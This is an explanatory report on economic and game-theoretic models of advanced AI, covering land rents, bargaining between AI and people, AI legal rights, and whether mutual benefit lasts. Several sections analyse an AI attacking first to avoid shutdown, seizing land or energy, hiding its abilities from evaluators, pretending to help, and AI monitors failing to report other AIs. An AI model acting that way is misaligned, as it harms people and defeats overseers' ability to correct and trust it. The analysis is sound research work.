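Cheaper AI could make land more expensive even if machines didn't use any. When people spend less on services that AI can provide, they have more money to bid for homes near the sea. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), this raises rents only if total spending on AI services falls, which depends on how much more people buy when the price drops.

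Suppose people have 100 units of a general-purpose resource that they can either use directly or turn into AI services, plus a fixed amount of land. If they care equally about land and about using the resource directly, Song's equation makes total land rent equal to whatever is left of the 100 after they pay for AI services. The table shows what happens when the price of those services halves:

| | Spending on AI services | Land rent |
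|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 40 | 60 |
| People buy 1.5 times as much | 30 | 70 |
| People buy twice as much | 40 | 60 |
| People buy three times as much | 60 | 40 |

The last row is the Jevons paradox again, and it leaves people with less to spend on land.

In this model, AI services need no land, so people compete for it only with each other. If data centres and solar panels also bid for land, rents would be higher than the equation implies. Song used AI tools extensively, including for the derivations, and notes that someone still has to check all the proofs by hand. The basic equation is simple enough to check, but the more elaborate results deserve some caution.

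Owners of compute can't count on high rents either. Song finds that if better technology lets the same chips do more, and demand for what they produce is already met, the rent on chips falls almost to zero. The rent stays high only when chips limit how much people can get. Owning a share of today's data centres might therefore be a poor substitute for owning land.

### How far the comparison with horses goes

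The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors, trucks and cars took over most of their work. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) cites the economist Wassily Leontief's 1983 warning that machines could replace human workers in the same way.

Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their upkeep came to cost more than their work was worth. The city land used for stables and the time people spent looking after horses both had more profitable uses. Smith notes that feed wasn't the main problem, since food was getting cheaper. Horses now survive mostly because people enjoy them. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, predicts that some human jobs, such as those in professional sport, will survive for similar reasons,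 but argues that no economic law would provide enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

The comparison with horses is a fair answer to the claim that comparative advantage alone will protect people, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to them, because horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. When city land became more valuable, the gains went to stable owners. Their owners also decided how many foals to breed and when to send a horse to slaughter. People don't need an employer's permission to have children, and they can elect governments that tax landowners and pay pensions to people who no longer work.

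People with little property and no political power have sometimes been treated more like horses. Smith mentions that growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine in India that killed millions in the late 1800s. The land was used to grow crops for distant buyers who could pay more than local people. India was under British rule, and hardly any Indians could vote. The famine suggests that markets can deprive people of food as well as horses, and that people are protected mainly by their property and political power.

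### Who should own what

Most people in rich countries live on wages, so if wages fell they would need another source of income. Growiec and colleagues surveyed the main policy proposals, from taxes on robots and energy to permits for using compute. They argue that under full automation, the share of income going to the owners of machines, including compute and robots, would rise towards 100%, so only policies that spread the income from capital would reduce inequality for long. One option is a universal basic income that is funded by taxing capital income and rises with it. Another is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the capital itself. Few people have such a stake today. On a scale where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything, US stock ownership scores above 0.9.

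Growiec and colleagues expect machines to be the scarcest input, while Korinek expects land to be. People can build more machines, which tends to reduce what each one earns, but they can't build more land. If Korinek is right, giving people shares in robot companies but no land could still leave most of the gains with landowners. Taxing income from both machines and land would protect people whichever is scarcer. Land is also easier to tax, because taxing it can't reduce the amount available. In the worked example, a 56% tax on land rent, shared out equally, would support as many people as owning 56% of the land.

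Dividing land equally can make people's use of it less equal, so a reform has to consider how income and other wealth are distributed. In Song's model, a person's use of a scarce good depends on both their income and how much of the good they own. Suppose the two count equally, and that Ann has 80% of the income and 20% of the land, while Bob has the reverse. Each can then afford to use half the land. If the government splits the land equally but leaves incomes alone, Ann can afford 65% and Bob only 35%.

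Korinek lists further options in the second 2018 version. Governments could steer research towards technology that helps people, pay everyone a subsistence income, or create what he calls a human reservation by giving people restricted property rights. If those rights let people lease their land but not sell it, they would prevent the slow loss of ownership in the earlier example, but they would also stop someone from selling land to pay for an operation or a move to another country.

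A subsistence income has to keep up with the price of what people need. A payment of $12,000 a year is enough when food and housing cost $9,000, but not if bids from machines push that cost to $18,000. A payment tied to land rents would rise with those bids, although not always by as much as the price of food.

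## When would an AI with its own aims trade rather than take?

In Korinek's model, people could live on rent after their wages collapsed, as long as nobody took their land. An AI system seeking resources for its own ends could pay the owners or try to seize their property. Political scientists and economists have long studied the same choice among states, rulers and bandits, and have found that the strong often do better by making a deal.

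### Why most disputes end in a deal

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard bargaining model of war in 1995. In it, two sides want the same prize, and either can fight for it. The winner takes all of it, but fighting harms both sides.

Suppose an AI and humans both want the same 100 units of land and energy. If they fought a war for them, the AI would have a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 units in the fighting.

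AI's expected gain from war: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

People's expected gain from war: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

Both sides prefer a split to war if it gives the AI between 50 and 70 units. The AI would rather fight if it gets less than 50, and people would rather fight if it gets more than 70. The range is 20 units wide because the two sides together save 20 units by not fighting.

The deal can work even if neither side cares about the other. But its terms depend on how strong each side is, not on what each side needs. If the AI were certain to win, it would accept nothing below 90 units, and people would have to live on 10 or less.

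Fearon argues that wars still happen mainly because the two sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between AI systems and people.

### Misjudging who would win

Suppose an AI and people could fight over 100 units of resources, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The AI puts its chance of winning at 80%, so it wants at least 70 units. People put the AI's chance at 40% and their own at 60%, so they want at least 50. No deal is possible, because together they want 120 units. With these losses, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate of its chance is no more than 20 percentage points above people's estimate.

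The odds of winning a war against AI systems would be harder to estimate than those against a human enemy, whose tanks generals can count and whose past wars they can study. Nobody has ever fought a war against AI systems. Goldstein points out that an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, and that biological weapons may not work against software. Developers also can't reliably predict how a system will pursue its goals, especially in unfamiliar situations.

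Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, since two sides with no idea who would win could both put their chances at 50%. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about the odds, partly because many people may refuse to believe that software could fight them. People who were certain of winning would demand at least 90 units. Each side also has a reason to bluff, which is easier when the other can't check its strength.

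Unlike generals, developers can run copies of a system through thousands of tests. This helps only if the system behaves in a test as it would in a real conflict.

### Bargaining with a side that is getting stronger

Now suppose that the AI's chance of winning will later rise from 60% to 90%. It could then expect 80 units from a war, and people could expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. The least that people would accept rather than fight falls from 30 units to zero, so they have a reason to act while their chance of winning is still 40%.

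Whether an AI and humans would fight depends on how much is at stake later and how quickly the balance of power shifts. Suppose they have 100 units to divide every year for ten years, and a war settles who gets everything from then on. If people have a 40% chance of winning a war in the first year and fighting costs them 10 units, they can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 units from it. If the AI's chance of winning jumps to 90% after that year, a war in the second year would be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 units to people, so the AI would never have to offer them more than 80 units in total over the remaining nine years. To keep the peace, it would have to give them the other 310 units in the first year, when there are only 100 to give. It could promise to give more later, but nothing would hold it to the promise, so people would expect to do better by fighting in the first year.

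The same change is much less dangerous if it happens evenly over the decade. A war in the second year would then still be worth about 320 units to people, so 70 units in the first year would be enough to keep them from fighting. Fearon argued in a later paper that rational rivals can often reach bargains during gradual shifts in power, so Goldstein worries most about sudden ones.

AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, but in 2023 the computer scientist Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that many of these apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tests. AI systems may also speed up AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

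Some disputes would be hard to settle because the thing in dispute is a source of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch has less power in every later dispute, and so do people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI systems improve and putting more effort into measuring what they can do.

For now, people who wanted to stop an AI system before it became a threat could usually switch it off, which would be more like cancelling a product than starting a war. Once a system can resist, trying to stop it early becomes dangerous, and a system that expects people to try has a reason to attack first.

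### How present law could make both sides strike first

An AI system is legally its owner's property. It can't own anything or enforce a contract, and its owner may retrain or delete it at any time. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that this gives a capable, misaligned system little reason to leave people alone. For example, if its goals overlap 40% with its owner's and a replacement's would overlap 80%, the owner has a strong reason to replace it, and the system can work this out.

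They model the situation as a game. For people, attacking means shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means any strategy that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

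Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much a side gains from a surprise attack. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do best to leave the other alone as long as it expected the same in return. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

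A right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. In their example, people would still make the AI work mostly for them, but would treat it well enough that it got 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling. People would get 3,500. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. Giving it the 1,000 it could get by rebelling would leave them with 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

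The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Any protection it gets requires people to give something up, so they would be tempted to withdraw that protection.

### Could contracts keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

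In their model, each such trade gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001 units, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a reason to keep trading.

This calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later trades less would generally just require more trades, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 units. Trading beats attacking only if the decline is less than 0.06% per trade. The two sides could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade if they traded daily, but by less than 1% a year if they traded monthly.

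For trade to last, the two sides also mustn't know when it will end. If both know which trade will be the last, each has a reason to attack just after it, and therefore a reason to attack before the other does. An AI that could foresee when people would have nothing left to sell might attack before then.

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to. How confident it must be that the other side will trade depends on how much trade is worth:

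| Total value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 6% |

Suppose, for example, that trading is worth 6,000 if the other side also trades. If there is an even chance that it will, trading is worth 3,000 on average. Attacking is worth the same, the average of 5,000 and 1,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest that legal rights could make an AI more confident that people will trade, by showing that they intend to.

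There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less violence today between Hindus and Muslims in places where the two groups had historically traded. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. It is also unclear whether such results would hold for AI systems, since the voters in the trial may have changed their minds about Palestinians as well as their own finances.

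The model also treats humanity as a single player. A company that had spent billions of dollars on an AI system would lose most of its investment if the system could work for itself, while everyone else would share the benefit of a lower risk of war. Companies are therefore unlikely to grant these rights voluntarily.

### When contracts stop helping

Salib and Goldstein expect legal rights to make a difference only for AI systems of moderate power. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights. A system that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself, and had nothing to gain from trading with them, would have no reason to respect a contract.

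They think an AI system would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point. It would need weapons that were cheap to make, left valuable resources intact and worked before people could respond. People could also increase the losses an AI would suffer if it attacked. One of the paper's suggestions is an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. In the first bargaining example, raising the AI's losses from war from 10 to 30 units would lower the least it would accept from 50 to 30. But people would risk setting off the emergency system by accident.

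A shortage of energy could end the incentive to trade much sooner. Salib and Goldstein, like Smith, base their hopes for trade on AI being short of chips, which people don't need to live. They accept that an AI limited by energy instead would have a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

### Four ways to restrain an AI that wants what people make

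Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more optimistic in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. In this scenario, he then removes people's defences one at a time.

People can fine the AI or cut off its electricity if it steals a resource such as zinc, but the threat works only if they would carry it out. If people would lose 20 units from a theft and 5 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc instead. If they would lose 30 from punishing it, they will let the theft go, and the AI will steal. People might therefore have to tolerate many small thefts, as shops tolerate some shoplifting.

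**Rival AIs.** Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring regions and people can move there. If the AI takes everything people in its region produce, many of them will move away. It may do better to leave them just enough that they stay.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose it can take 50 units every year, or 100 this year and only 20 a year afterwards. If d is what a unit next year is worth compared with one today, the two plans are worth:

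taking some every year: 50 ÷ (1 − d)

taking everything now: 100 + 20 × d ÷ (1 − d)

An AI that discounts the future by less than 37.5% a year does better by taking some of what people have rather than everything, so that they have enough left to choose to stay. However, people who leave can't take their land with them, and the AIs could agree to send them back.

Now suppose there is only one AI, it is patient, and people have nowhere else to go. Thompson borrows an argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that a ruler who expects to stay in power benefits when his subjects are productive. The same applies to the AI, because if it takes everything this year, people will have less reason to make zinc next year. It might even commit to a fixed tax to encourage people to produce more.

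Its subjects wouldn't necessarily live well. Thompson notes that the same reasoning would lead a slave owner to feed and educate slaves only as far as this made them more productive.

Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But to choose trade, it also has to expect people to stay useful. Suppose it discounts the future by only 1% a year, but each year there is a 40% chance that it will stop needing zinc from people. Its effective discount factor, d, is then 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ 0.59. That is below the threshold for trade, so it takes everything now, even though it cares almost as much about next year as this year.

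In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take people's zinc, so it has no stake in what they produce later. People respond by producing only what they need themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay them in advance. The model comes from economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

Suppose the AI would gain 10 units from buying zinc, or 6 from ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if the wait reduces the value of the deal by less than 40%. People don't need to organise a strike for this to work, because anyone who stockpiles zinc can expect to lose it.

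Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is too impatient to care about what they will produce later.

### What if the AI wants the land?

Thompson's argument also depends on the AI wanting something that people will keep making. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, since the AI might have better uses for its machine time than making zinc.

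But people also use land and energy. Suppose the AI collects 50 units a year in tax from a region, but could get 300 a year by replacing the people there with robots and solar panels. Taking everything would then give it 100 units this year and 300 in every later year. Patience would no longer protect people, because the more the AI cared about the future, the more it would gain by replacing them.

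Payment in advance fails for a similar reason. Farmers can refuse to grow wheat, but they can't withhold a field that already exists. They could threaten to ruin it, but that would hurt them too.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI. He says it would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to stop harming them by accident, for instance with pollution. But an AI that needs no human work may still need land, and people can pay it only with something it wants. His three conditions are therefore too few, because they apply to an AI that depends on human production, and much less to one that competes for the resources people need to produce anything.

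### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligent AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace replies that ants could do plenty of useful things for us. They could clean narrow pipes, keep pests off crops or stay out of our kitchens in exchange for food. We don't trade with them mainly because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, so the comparison leaves out one of the most important differences between the two cases.

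Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee good terms. Suppose a colony of talking ants lives on a building site worth $100,000, and the builder could poison them for $50. The ants could offer to leave in exchange for sugar, but the builder would never give them more than $50 worth, a tiny fraction of the site's value, because poisoning them would be cheaper. If they could also inspect the building's pipes every year, they could charge for that too, until a robot could do it for less.

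Being able to talk to someone also doesn't mean you can trust them. Both the ants and the builder would have to keep their bargain, and the builder could accept the ants' help and then poison them. Courts solve this problem between people, but a court can't protect the weaker side from someone powerful enough to ignore it. Goldstein uses ants to show where the bargaining model stops applying. Someone who steps on an anthill hardly needs a strategy, because the ants can't do them much harm in return.

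### The case for compromise, and its price

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI systems with their own aims would probably compromise with people. War is risky and wasteful, and systems that could own property and trade would have a safer way to pursue their aims. He also doubts that AI systems would all unite against people, since their goals may differ.

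If there are many AI systems, they would need a way to settle disputes among themselves, and the law already offers one. A system that helped rob people might worry that stronger systems would rob it next. But a group can respect property among its own members while taking it from others, as European settlers in North America did.

Those settlers also show how quickly a preference for trade can change. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in 1994 that settlers mostly negotiated for Native American land while they had a lot to lose by fighting, though often on terms that favoured themselves. In their account, settlers took more land by force once a standing army meant they had less to lose. By the same reasoning, an AI's record of honest trading is weak evidence of what it would do once it had less to lose by fighting.

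Even if the compromise lasts, AI systems might end up owning most of the world's wealth without breaking any laws. Suppose they start with 1%, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's wealth grows by 3%. They would own half after about 70 years and 99% after about 140.

People would be about eight times as rich after 70 years, but their wealth would buy less land if AI systems were also bidding for it. The AI could also spend its own wealth on weapons and political influence, so peaceful trade could raise its chance of winning a war. People who foresaw this would again have a reason to act early.

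To address this objection, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, and would penalize each violation according to how much power the AI stood to gain, even if it had not yet done any harm. They argue that a moderately powerful AI without legal rights would attack anyway, so granting it rights would at worst delay the conflict. This is true only if their prisoner's dilemma describes the situation correctly. If the AI would have left people alone, or if people could have stopped it while it was poor, rights that let it grow rich could make things worse.

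None of these rules would stop AI systems from saving more than people do. A tax on their wealth could, but it would also have to leave them better off than fighting would. In the first bargaining example, an AI with a 60% chance of winning would fight rather than accept less than 50 of the 100 units. If its chance were 20%, it would accept 10. People could therefore set a much higher tax while AI systems were still weak, but they would then have to keep those systems weak enough to go on paying it.

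## Does mutual benefit last once AI no longer needs people?

A deal that avoids a war can still leave people worse off than they were before AI. To gain from AI, people would need a mutualism, a relationship that leaves each partner better off than it would be without the other. People and AI systems have something like this today, because AI does useful work and people supply its chips, power and repairs. Several researchers have modelled what would happen if AI stopped needing people for these.

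### What holds unequal partners together

Nearly all animal, plant and fungal cells contain mitochondria, which release energy from food. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that moved into a larger cell well over a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the host cell's nucleus, so mitochondria can't live alone and the host largely controls them.

This partnership has lasted because cells still need mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, has none. It gets its energy by breaking down food without oxygen. Its ancestors still needed mitochondria to help build parts of certain proteins, until they picked up bacterial genes that did the job elsewhere in the cell. The lineage then no longer needed its mitochondria and lost them.

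A partner that is still useful may also try to take without giving. Soybean plants feed bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plants can use. If the bacteria in one part of the root stop supplying nitrogen, the plant reduces its support for them, a response that works only because the bacteria need the plant.

Domesticated animals have lasted too, but on human terms. There are more than 20 billion chickens, so by biology's usual measure, the number of offspring, chickens have benefited greatly from people. Yet people decide how chickens live and when they die, which is presumably not the kind of partnership people hope to have with AI. Mohseni uses such cases to answer the objection that very unequal partners often stay together. The weaker partner survives because the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction. Most American horses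 disappeared once tractors and cars replaced them.

### Better off than what?

The relevant baseline for a deal with AI is people's disagreement point, which is what they would get if bargaining failed, rather than what they had before AI existed. Suppose people had 100 units of resources before AI, but would have only 50 if they refused a deal, because an AI could outbid them for land and energy. They would do better to accept 51 than to refuse. The deal would be peaceful and waste nothing, but it would leave them with about half of what they used to have.

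Mohseni studies this problem by having people and an AI divide a single resource. The AI's independence is the fraction of its full output it could produce without people. Its care for people is the alignment number α from the start of the report, which runs from 0 (no care) to 1 (complete alignment).

Before AI, people have the whole resource. AI then makes each unit more productive in human hands, so people can be as well off as before with less:

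people's payoff = 1 − e^(−productivity × share)

before AI: 1 − e^(−1 × 1) ≈ 0.63

with AI, at ten times the productivity: 1 − e^(−10 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63

In this example people need a tenth of the resource to match their earlier position.

### Why trade stops being enough

An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only if their help is worth at least as much. If it could produce 85% of its full output alone, it would give up at most 15% of the resource to keep their help:

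| AI's independence | Most it would give people | Enough, if they need 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes |
| 85% | 15% | Yes |
| 95% | 5% | No |
| 100% | 0% | No |

The AI's capability doesn't affect this table. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, its output rises tenfold both with and without people's help, so the fraction it would give up stays the same. A very capable AI that still needed people could therefore be a better partner than a weaker one that didn't.

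Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that mutual benefit will last. It implies that people add something to the AI's output, but they might increase that output by only 5% while needing 10% of it. Competition between AI systems for human help could raise what people get, though only up to the value of that help.

People may also lose out long before the last row. The table shows the most the AI would give, and an AI with strong bargaining power could offer much less. It might give people just enough to keep them working, or enough to match their disagreement point if that is higher. In Mohseni's illustrative path of AI development, people need a third of the resource. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI is two thirds independent, but people fall below their earlier position when it is only about one third independent.

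People would also have leverage if they could make the AI worse off. A fully independent AI would give people the tenth of its output they need if refusing would cause it to lose more than that. The ability to destroy 20 units of output would threaten 20% of the output of an AI that produces 100 units, but only 2% of the output of one that produces 1,000. A way to disable a fixed fraction of all AI chips would remain effective as AI grew, as long as AI systems couldn't get around it. Even then, the relationship would no longer be a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

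### How much would the AI have to care?

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't threaten it, they can keep their earlier position only if it cares about them. Giving people a tenth of the resource costs the AI a tenth of its capability in output, and gives people a payoff of 0.63. The AI gains from this only if:

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 0.1 × capability

At a capability of 10, the cost is 1 unit of output, so α must be more than 1 ÷ 1.63, or about 0.61. The required care rises with capability because the same tenth of the resource could produce more and more for the AI. But the result changes if human productivity rises in step with the AI's capability, so that people need less of the resource:

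| AI's capability | Minimum care if people always need 10% | Share people need if their productivity keeps pace | Minimum care in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 10% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1% | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.61 |

These values are lower bounds. If the AI had all the bargaining power, the level of care it would need (α) would be 0.73, 0.96 and 0.996 in the second column, and 0.73 throughout the last. The exact values depend on the units used for the two payoffs. The important difference is that the required α approaches 1 in the second column but stays constant in the last.

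Much therefore depends on whether AI systems have insatiable goals. Mohseni ran the model with more than 16,000 combinations of parameter values. About 42% of the combinations required care of at least 0.9 when the AI's goals grew in value with its capability, and none did when they didn't. The results also depend on the formula for people's payoff, which can never exceed 1 however much they receive, while the AI's output can grow without limit. An AI that weighed the two against each other would need to care very strongly about people to give them anything.

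An AI can also care about the wrong thing. Suppose developers train it to value people's reported satisfaction, but only a tenth of that measure reflects how people are really doing. An AI with a care of 0.94 for the measure would then bargain as if its care for people were about 0.61.

### Objections to Mohseni's argument

A richer economy might need only a tiny share of its resources to support people. Mohseni accepts this, and the last column of the table shows how much it could help. But greater wealth gives an AI that doesn't care about people no reason to give up even that share. People also can't live on less and less forever. Better farming could greatly reduce the land each person needs, but a human body will still need about 100 watts of food energy.

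Another objection is that an AI with no use for people could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then lose nothing, although the partnership would be over. They end up worse off only if the AI wants resources they have, which is likely if its goals are insatiable.

An AI with satiable goals could still clash with people over control. If people want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care enough to accept correction that might interfere with its goals. In one of Mohseni's extensions, if people value control and consumption equally, the AI needs a care level of at least 0.5 when there is an even chance that they will use full control to correct it, and about 0.67 when they certainly will. At least when the AI has the power to refuse, more effective oversight requires an AI that is more willing to accept correction.

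Laws might protect people regardless of what the AI cares about, but someone has to enforce them. People can do this while they can still impose large enough penalties on the AI. After that, enforcement would have to come from another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about people, or from a restriction built into the first AI. Mohseni counts such a restriction as a form of alignment. This is partly a matter of definition, but developers would have to solve much the same technical problem whatever the restriction is called.

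### Getting through the transition

If people expected a worse deal later, they could halt AI development while they still had leverage. This might leave both sides worse off, as can happen when rivals fight because one is getting stronger. A moderately caring AI could even make a halt more likely. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt at a loss to both sides in 65% of the situations tested if the AI doesn't care about them, and in 86% if its level of care is 0.8. The more caring AI gives people a better deal today, so they have more to lose by continuing. These halts disappear only when its level of care is above about 0.995.

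To decide when to halt an AI, people need to know how capable it is. But if they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI has a reason to seem weaker than it is. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 units to the AI, and tests catch 70% of attempts to hide its ability. Hiding is then worth 30 units on average, so the AI will hide its ability if the drawbacks of doing so add up to less than that. This applies whether or not the AI cares about people, so catching an AI hiding its ability wouldn't show that it was misaligned. Mohseni recommends basing the decision to halt on more than capability.

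AI systems that care about people would also have to survive competition with systems that don't. Suppose caring systems give people 10% of their resources, while uncaring ones keep everything but lose half of it if monitors catch them. If monitors catch 20% of the uncaring systems, those systems also lose 10% on average, so neither kind has an advantage.

The balance can tip suddenly if the monitors are AI systems too. Suppose the monitors would catch 40% of uncaring systems if they were all reliable, but uncaring monitors never report anyone. While most systems care about people, the average penalty is above 10% and the uncaring systems die out. Once more than half are uncaring, the penalty falls below 10% and the uncaring systems take over. Mohseni therefore suggests choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

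### Helping people as insurance

In that example, AI systems lose by caring about people and gain nothing, so only penalties can keep them caring. Lo and Zhao describe how helping people could benefit the AI systems that do it, even if nobody punishes those that don't.

The paper studies lineages of AI systems, such as the copies of one model family, which pass on their behaviour from one training and deployment cycle to the next. A system can put all its resources into making more systems like itself, or spend some of them on helping people. Occasionally a failure hits the whole lineage at once. People then decide which systems to restore, and prefer those that have helped them.

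Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a failure in each cycle, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, and people restore every helpful system and no others. The table shows what happens to lineages that help to different degrees. The last column compares each lineage's long-run growth with that of a lineage that loses no growth by helping and recovers fully from every failure.

| Share of systems that help | Growth lost in a normal cycle | Systems restored after a failure | Average growth lost per cycle |
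|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | None | Wiped out by the first failure |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 10% | All | 9.8% |

Selection favours the lineage in which 20% help, because it gives up a little growth in most cycles to avoid being nearly wiped out in a few. This happens even if no system understands the tradeoff, since lineages with too little or too much helpful behaviour grow more slowly over time.

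Mutual dependence alone is not enough for mutual benefit to last; people must also prefer to restore helpful systems. If they restored all systems equally, selection would favour systems that don't help at all, even if AI depended on people completely. Helpful systems might make people richer and better at repairing AI, but every lineage would share that benefit, while only the helpful ones would use resources to provide it.

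AI's ability to recover by itself makes the insurance less valuable. With perfect choices by people and the same failure rate and cost:

favoured share of helping = 0.02 ÷ 0.10 − 0.98 × (AI's own capacity to restore itself ÷ people's capacity)

If AI systems can repair themselves at a tenth of human capacity, the favoured share falls from 20% to about 10%. Above roughly a fifth of human capacity, the share is zero. So helping can disappear while people are still much better at repairing AI systems than the systems are themselves.

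People's mistakes have a similar effect. If people restore 90% of helpful systems and 10% of the others, selection favours only about 8% helping, even when AI can't restore itself at all. If people's accuracy is below about 86%, selection favours no helping.

The result also requires systems in the same lineage to behave differently. Copies with identical weights might all do the same thing, and then a lineage couldn't insure itself by having a few helpful members. Lo and Zhao find that in that case selection favours either constant helping or no helping. With the numbers used here, it favours constant helping only if AI's capacity to restore itself is below about 0.6% of people's.

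### Better incentives, and how they could fail

People could reward helpful systems in normal times as well as after failures. If a perfectly targeted reward offsets the 10% disadvantage of helping, selection favours systems that always help, however good AI becomes at restoring itself. Customers already do something like this by paying for useful AI, but they mainly reward systems for being useful to them, whatever the effect on others.

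Evaluating AI systems also takes effort, and people who don't do it can benefit from the work of those who do. In Lo and Zhao's model, careful evaluation dies out if everyone shares its benefits equally. It can last if evaluators get enough extra benefit, but only once enough people take part to influence how AI behaves. A public agency could avoid some of this problem by making everyone contribute.

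AI lineages could also switch from helping people to keeping their own backups as insurance. In the example, a lineage that spends 1% of its resources on helping people gets 10% of its systems restored. If spending the same 1% on backups would restore more than 10%, selection favours backups and eliminates helping. The change is abrupt, so a long record of helpful behaviour would give little warning of it.

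Even without better backups, growth in the number of AI systems can leave people with too little repair capacity for each one. Suppose an AI system's capacity to restore itself is a twentieth of the human capacity available per system. If the number of systems grows fivefold while people's total repair capacity stays the same, that ratio rises to a quarter, and selection no longer favours helping. This wouldn't apply to a repair that fixes every copy at once, such as a software patch.

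For now, people can simply refuse to deploy systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty on a system's growth. Suppose that evaluators misjudge 10% of systems, real helping costs 10%, and pretending to help costs 15% but always fools them. The table shows how fast each kind grows compared with a selfish system that nobody penalizes:

| Penalty | Selfish | Really helpful | Pretending to help |
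|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% |
| 90% | 19% | 82% | 85% |

Penalties between about 12% and 56% favour systems that really help. Weaker penalties favour selfish systems, and stronger ones favour systems that only pretend to help, because helpful systems are sometimes penalised by mistake while systems that pretend well never are. Better evaluation or making pretence harder would widen the range that favours real help.

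Good behaviour established in this way may not last if people lose control over which systems spread. In another example, people no longer favour helpful systems, being fully helpful reduces a system's spread by 5% per AI cycle, and there are 50 cycles in a human generation. The ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems then falls by more than 90% in one generation.

### Would there be enough help for people to survive?

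In the model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster, while selfish activity slows its growth or makes it shrink. Once AI is so abundant that its effects outweigh everything else, people survive only if helpful systems do more good in total than selfish ones do harm. If one helpful system does as much good as one selfish system does harm, more than half of the systems must help. If only 20% help, each must do more than four times as much good as each selfish system does harm. Selection stops at the level of help that is best for the AI lineage, which could easily be too low for people to survive.

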